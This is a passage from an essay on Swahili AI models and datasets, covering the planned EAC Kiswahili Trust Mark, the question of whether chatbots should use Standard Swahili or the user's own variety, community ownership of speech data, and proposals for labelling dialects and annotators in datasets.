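In Barcelona in March 2026, the GSMA, the trade association of mobile phone operators, showed what it described as the first open Swahili reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem step by step before it answers. According to Tech-ish's *GSMA launches Swahili AI reasoning model at MWC 2026* (2026), it can browse web pages, translate them into Swahili and answer questions. MeetKai Zambia developed the model, and although Swahili is not Zambia's main language, a Zambian team can hire Swahili speakers. The task may influence the model's style more than the developer's location does, since a system that mostly translates foreign web pages into Swahili is likely to write Swahili that reads like a translation.

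Pawa AI has paid more attention to how people talk. The Tanzanian firm Sartify launched it as an assistant for people who use both Swahili and English because, its chief executive said, existing systems missed the nuances of Swahili (The Citizen's *Firm introduces AI Swahili assistant*). The company now has an office in Nairobi and sells voice assistants to businesses. It is working on local expressions and on conversations that switch between Swahili and English, according to *AI gets chatty in Swahili* (Russo, 2026). Users of the demonstration can choose among three voices and two models, but Russo does not list a choice between Tanzanian and Kenyan Swahili. The service covers seven countries, including Botswana and the United Kingdom but not the DR Congo.

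Google is involved in several of these decisions. It trains models that write Swahili, runs a translation service whose output ends up in other people's datasets, and has worked with the region's Swahili bodies on a list of AI terms. In May 2026, Tanzania's language council, BAKITA, was also in talks with Google, Meta, TikTok and UNESCO about the use of Swahili online, according to *Makonda sings praises of Kiswahili as the only African language* (Daily News, 2026).

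### The Trust Mark and the schoolbook committee

The East African Community, whose eight member states include Tanzania, Kenya, Uganda, Burundi and the DR Congo, has a Kiswahili Commission. In Bujumbura in July 2026, the Commission and GIZ, Germany's development agency, announced that they had begun work on a Kiswahili Trust Mark (*Alama ya Uthibitisho wa Kiswahili*). According to EAC Germany's *East Africa Puts Kiswahili at the Heart of the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2026), the mark will certify how well AI models "understand, speak and serve Kiswahili", and a public register will list certified systems. Consultations over the following year will settle the details.

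Any history of Swahili invites a comparison with the Inter-Territorial Language Committee, which approved schoolbooks for the British territories.

| | Committee, 1930s | Trust Mark, as planned in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | Four British-ruled territories | The Kiswahili Commission of eight independent states, with GIZ |
| Who judges | Two of four appointed readers; no African members until 1939 | Judges not yet named |
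| What they judge | The language of a manuscript, after education directors had judged its content | Linguistic quality, accuracy of terms, cultural context and safety |
| What failing means | No printed approval and a poor chance of school sales | Not announced; presumably no entry in the register |

A publisher could print an unapproved Swahili book in 1935, and a company will presumably be able to offer an uncertified chatbot in 2027. The Committee got its power from education departments that bought approved books, and the mark could get the same power if ministries bought only certified systems. Both schemes also come with an official vocabulary. Along with the mark, the Kiswahili Commission and Google presented a list of Swahili AI terms and asked for comments. The Swahili bodies named as partners in that list are all Tanzanian: BAKITA, its Zanzibari counterpart BAKIZA, and TATAKI,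 the Swahili institute of the University of Dar es Salaam. Kenya had no Swahili council that could take part, though its education minister said in August that he had asked for a first draft of plans for one (The Citizen's *Kakama urges research collaboration to drive Kiswahili's digital development* (2026)).

The differences are just as large. East African governments own the new scheme and can change it, whereas the Committee answered to colonial education departments. The Congo and Burundi, which had no say in the 1920s, belong to the Community that runs the mark. The criteria are also broader. The Committee's readers judged only language, so they could pass a correct but lifeless book, while the new scheme also considers cultural context and could fail a chatbot for that fault. The Kiswahili Commission's head, Caroline Asiimwe, has said that models must reflect the "richness and evolving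 nature" of Swahili, so she evidently does not want them to write only from the dictionary.

A model is also harder to approve than a book. A reader could check a manuscript line by line and be sure that every pupil would get the same text. A chatbot writes something new each time, and its developer may replace it within months, so judges can only sample its answers to a set of prompts and would have to do so again for each version. The choice of prompts therefore matters a great deal. If a model answered a Sheng question in good Sheng, a judge of linguistic quality who goes by the dictionary would mark the answer down, while a judge of cultural context might give it full marks. The result would depend on weights that the organisers have yet to set. If all the prompts were in Standard Swahili, a model that failed to understand Sheng at all could still pass.

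The mark may also have less power over the largest developers than the Committee had over publishers. OpenAI probably wouldn't change its models to satisfy a few ministries, but a small regional firm might have to, in which case the mark would most affect the developers who already know the region best. The organisers are consulting Google and Pawa AI, among others, along with the Tanzanian and Zanzibari councils. Both companies make systems that the mark could assess, so the organisers will need to keep the companies' advice separate from the judging. The Committee had a similar overlap, since its members included representatives of missions that printed Swahili books.

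### One standard for everyone

The case for having every model write Standard Swahili is stronger than the standard's history might suggest. Schools across the region teach it, including in Kivu, and no other variety reaches as many people. It is also the variety that fluent speakers most often need help to write. The Kiswahili Commission is even looking for partners to train journalists who lack proficiency in Swahili, as The Citizen's *EAC Kiswahili commission opens debate on artificial intelligence's role in advancing Kiswahili* reports. Someone writing to the land office gains more from a model that produces good formal prose than from one that writes the way they already talk.

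How widely people understand the standard depends on the place and the subject. Aid translators in the eastern Congo worried that coastal Swahili would garble health messages there, partly because it uses *hasi* for a negative test. Tanzanians also have trouble with technical subjects. *From Swahili to screens*, based on interviews in Tanzania, counts direct translations of English computing terms among the obstacles to learning digital skills. A defender of the standard can fairly reply that both problems come from hard words, which a model can avoid without leaving the standard. "If the test shows that someone is not sick" is easy to say in Standard Swahili too. But somebody has to notice which words are hard, and a team in Dar es Salaam may not notice those that are hard in Bukavu. Nobody has measured how much of a chatbot's Swahili people in different places understand. A researcher could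 do it cheaply by giving readers in several towns the same ten replies and asking them to explain the instructions in each one.

The second argument for the standard is that governments have accepted it. Colonial officials picked it, but independent governments kept it, taught it and examined pupils in it, and a government has a better claim to choose a public language than a company in California does. The Citizen's *Kiswahili enters AI era as regional leaders plan to converge in Bujumbura* also credits standard terms with lowering costs at border posts, although it gives no figures. That supports using shared terms on customs forms, but two traders who both write *forodha* ("customs") on a form can still bargain in their own Swahili. States accept the standard for schools, laws and offices, but none has ruled on how people should chat with a friend, and people now use chatbots for casual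 conversation as well as paperwork. Supporters of the standard could answer that a model can't always tell whether a casual or official style is needed, and that a slightly stiff reply does less harm than a sloppy official letter. They are probably right when a message gives no clue.

The third argument is that text in African languages is scarce. Context, a news site, reported that a Nigerian student who wanted to build a Hausa model could find no English texts online with Hausa translations. The filtered web text that researchers use contains less than a hundredth as much Swahili as Dutch. Splitting this small supply among Tanzanian, Kenyan and Congolese models would make all of them worse.

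This is true of separate models but not of one model that learns several varieties, since coastal text improved the Congo Swahili translation system. Anyone who labels the varieties can pool the text without treating them as the same. People are harder to pool, which makes the argument from scarcity stronger than its supporters usually make it. Each variety needs its own test questions, example answers and raters, and a project that can afford ten good raters has to decide where they come from. Ten raters from one city would agree more often and cost less to manage.

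### Matching the user

Another answer is that a model should reply in whichever variety the user writes. The man from Kivu in Nairobi changed his Swahili for a driver who might not have understood him. A model trained on millions of pages should be able to understand him, so it should do the adjusting. Some developers are already working towards this. Pawa AI wants its assistants to follow conversations that switch between Swahili and English. *SW-FillMask*, a small model that predicts missing words, was trained on the mixed Swahili that Kenyans write because most earlier models had been trained only on formal, clean text.

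Imitation can turn into caricature, as raters of English varieties found with GPT-4. Better data may not fix this, as is usually assumed, because GPT-4 imitated people more competently than the older model but also stereotyped them more. A developer could instead require speakers' approval before a model writes in their variety. The model would understand Sheng from launch but write it only after Sheng speakers had rated its Sheng as natural. Until then, it would reply in plain, friendly Standard Swahili, which would be dull but would avoid insulting anyone.

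A harder problem is that matching the user's dialect means guessing something about the user. Suppose the man in Nairobi types to a chatbot instead of talking to a driver. To sound less Congolese, he uses the Tanzanian prefix *wa-*, but his verbs still have the Congolese *-ak-*. A model could recognise him as Congolese and reply with *batoto* and *ba-* prefixes. That would reveal his origin, perhaps to someone looking over his shoulder, when he was trying to hide it.

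Supporters of matching can answer this with a rule that the model uses the dialect forms a user has written and never adds others that usually go with them. Under that rule the man gets *wa-* in reply. A user who writes *maji mingi* may get *mingi*, but not a reply full of slang that she hasn't used. The rule also limits caricature, which consists largely of features the user didn't supply. One drawback is that the first reply to a short message will be close to the standard, so a Sheng speaker may find the chatbot distant at first. The rule also doesn't stop a model from inferring, without saying so, that a writer of dialect is uneducated, and that inference can lead to worse advice in any variety.

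Errors in identifying Sheng will be common even without prejudice. Suppose 9% of Kenyan messages are in Sheng, roughly the share one study found in YouTube comments, and a model recognises 90% of them but also mistakes 5% of the other messages for Sheng. Out of 1,000 messages, it would reply in Sheng to 81 people who wrote it and about 46 who did not, so more than a third of its Sheng replies would go to the wrong people.

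Many users want standard Swahili even when they write in another variety. A pupil who asks in Sheng for help with an *insha* ("composition") needs an essay that an examiner will accept, so the chatbot can explain the mistakes in Sheng and write the corrected text in the standard. It's less clear how it should reply to people who write casually but would feel patronised by a casual reply. Some of the Kenyan students who rated coastal Swahili as the most correct may well be among them. A setting that lets users choose would help, but most people never open the settings, and a message like *Nina homa kwa siku tatu* ("I have had a fever for three days") gives the model almost nothing to match. Matching therefore still needs a default, which someone has to choose.

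### Letting speech communities decide

Steven Bird is a linguist and computer scientist who works with Aboriginal communities in northern Australia. In *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology* (2020), he argues that technologists treat Indigenous languages as data ready for the taking, and that this pushes aside the local people who have authority over the knowledge in them. On this view, outsiders should ask what the community wants instead of arriving with a plan to collect 500 hours of speech. The community might want a recording of an elder's stories or help in the clinic, and might not want a chatbot at all.

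In *AI and the growth of Kiswahili*, Jackson Coy, a philosopher at the University of Dar es Salaam, asks who owns the growing collections of Swahili text and speech, who controls access to them and who profits. He calls for open governance in which speakers take part. East African Community officials also raised the issue of ownership in July, warning that regional innovators could lose out unless Africans own the datasets behind AI, according to Channel Africa's *EAC pushes to embed Kiswahili into AI systems*.

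A community can partly enforce such claims through the licence on its data. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, collected about 300 hours of Māori speech from volunteers in ten days in 2018 and used it to build its own speech recogniser. Under its licence, named after *kaitiakitanga* (guardianship), Te Hiku holds the recordings on behalf of the people who made them, outsiders need its permission to use them, and any use has to benefit Māori. Under the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, which lawyers at the University of Pretoria drew up for African data, users in Africa and other developing countries get easy terms, and users elsewhere are asked to share some of the benefit.

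Most Swahili data come on more open terms. *The Thiomi Dataset* (Mutisya, Mugane and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 601,000 approved sentences and 385,000 recordings in ten languages, including Kikuyu and Wolof, collected with the help of over 100 contributors. Its community platform gathered the material for every language except Swahili. The licence lets anyone use the dataset, commercially or not, if they credit the source. Common Voice (2026) waives copyright in its Swahili recordings, but forbids users to identify speakers or host copies of the dataset elsewhere. In both cases the community supplies the speech but has no say afterwards in what anyone builds with it. One advantage of openness is that a student in Kisumu can start work without anyone's permission. The East African states called for both shared open datasets and African ownership of language data in the same declaration.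 A licence with different terms for users in different places is about the only way to get some of each.

Licences are also limited because they cover recordings and texts, not a way of speaking. Speakers in Lamu could refuse to give a company their recordings, but they couldn't stop it from training a model on Kiamu songs from YouTube, or from releasing a model that writes bad Kiamu because it was trained on too little of it.

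The main objection is that it isn't obvious who speaks for a community. It isn't clear whether a lorry driver in Kampala should have as much say over Swahili as a poet in Mombasa. Sheng has no elders or council. Where institutions do exist, they may represent only one kind of speaker. The Quechua academy in Cusco defends five vowels more strongly than many younger Quechua speakers do. The committee that tried to unite the Luhya languages in the 1940s set communities competing over whose variety would be chosen. A Kimvita council would probably consist of scholars, poets and religious teachers, who might give a model the language of classical Mombasa verse and leave out the way dockers talk. The council would then be sidelining speech in its own town, as the Committee did on the coast.

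Defenders of the community answer can accept most of this and still object to the comparison. The Committee did harm because it had sole authority over schoolbooks in four countries, and any group with that power would have done some. A local panel that controls only its own recordings can't forbid anybody else's. Its members can serve short terms, and organisers can draw some of them by lot from the people who gave recordings. Such a body can be modest. Chimerah, Juma and colleagues (2023), in *Msamiati wa Teknolojia Dijitali*, proposed Swahili terms for digital technology, starting with *alogaridhimu* for "algorithm". Ten contributors signed the list, a coordinator ran the project, and a fellowship at Stanford University paid for it. The contributors are hardly typical speakers, but readers know who they are, can write a rival list, and lose no contract if they prefer another word.

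Bird's later work favours the standard more than one might expect. In *Local Languages, Third Spaces, and Other High-Resource Scenarios* (2022), Bird separates standardised languages from local languages, which people speak among themselves, and contact languages, which they use with outsiders. People don't necessarily want a machine, which is an outsider, to address them in the language of the home. Swahili is all three kinds, depending on who is speaking it and where. Kiamu speakers in Lamu might want their dialect in an archive of recorded poetry and be content with Standard Swahili from a chatbot, or they might want the opposite. The only way to find out is to ask them properly, and none of the model projects has announced that it will.

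### What dataset makers can do under any answer

Defenders of the standard, developers who want to match their users and community councils all need to know which Swahili a dataset contains, but at present they usually can't find out. Four habits would fix most of this problem, even before people agree on who should decide.

Dataset makers can label each text or recording with its variety. The codes *swh* and *swc* only separate Congo Swahili from all other Swahili. The internet's standard for language tags lets people add a country and then, after an *x*, a label of their own. *sw-KE* is the Swahili of Kenya, and *sw-KE-x-sheng* would be Sheng. A country tag alone is too broad, since Kimvita, upcountry Kenyan Swahili and Sheng are all Kenyan. Register needs a separate label, because a sermon and a chat in Congo Swahili teach a model different things. Existing datasets tend to record either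 variety or register. The *Swahili Corpus* has files for parliament and social media but doesn't show where the writers came from, while *IARPA Babel Swahili Language Pack IARPA-babel202b-v1.0d* (Andresen, 2017) presents about 350 hours of telephone speech as the Swahili of a particular place. Speakers should supply the label where possible. Labellers should also be free to put "unknown" or "mixed", because otherwise the categories will look more clear-cut than the speech is.

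Dataset developers can publish each variety's share of the data, with separate figures for text and speech. For example, the Luhya part of Kencorpus is mostly Lulogooli by word count but mostly Lubukusu by hours of speech. Developers who filter web text should give the shares before and after each filter. Speakers from several countries could read a few hundred sampled pages from each stage, which would be enough to show whether one variety is disappearing.

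Developers can test each variety separately, because an average can hide poor results on the small ones. If 95% of a test is in Standard Swahili and 5% is in Sheng, a model that gets 90% of the standard questions and 40% of the Sheng ones right scores 87.5% overall. Doubling its Sheng score would raise the total by only two points, so a developer who watched only the total would have little reason to improve it. School tests are narrower still. NileAGI's Swahili test has 2,569 multiple-choice questions from the Swahili curriculum for Standards 3 to 7 and Forms 2 to 4. It is a sensible way to choose a model for a classroom, but it mostly tests the Swahili that schools mark as correct.

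Annotators' backgrounds belong in the documentation too. *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (2018), by Emily Bender and Batya Friedman, proposes a format with entries for the language variety, the speakers and the annotators. The better-known template, *Datasheets for Datasets* by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, covers data of every kind and has no question specifically about dialect. Brian Muhia's *Swahili Tz Hansard Datasheet*, for a collection of Tanzanian parliamentary records, uses a similar question-and-answer format. It gives the licence, a person to contact about errors, and plans for improving the software that reads the scanned pages, far more than most Swahili datasets provide. Adding entries for the language variety, speakers and annotators would take an afternoon.

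A dataset can describe its annotators' backgrounds without identifying them. Five annotators labelled the Swahili posts in AfriHate, few enough that an exact age, home town and mother tongue could identify each of them. A summary such as "Three grew up in Nairobi, one in Mombasa and one in Kisumu; all have degrees" is enough to show that nobody from Tanzania or the Congo judged the posts. The organisers of the Trust Mark could ask for the same details about their own judges and print separate results in the register for Standard Swahili, colloquial Kenyan Swahili and Congo Swahili. A hospital in Bukavu could use those results to tell whether its patients will understand the replies, which it can't tell from the word "certified".
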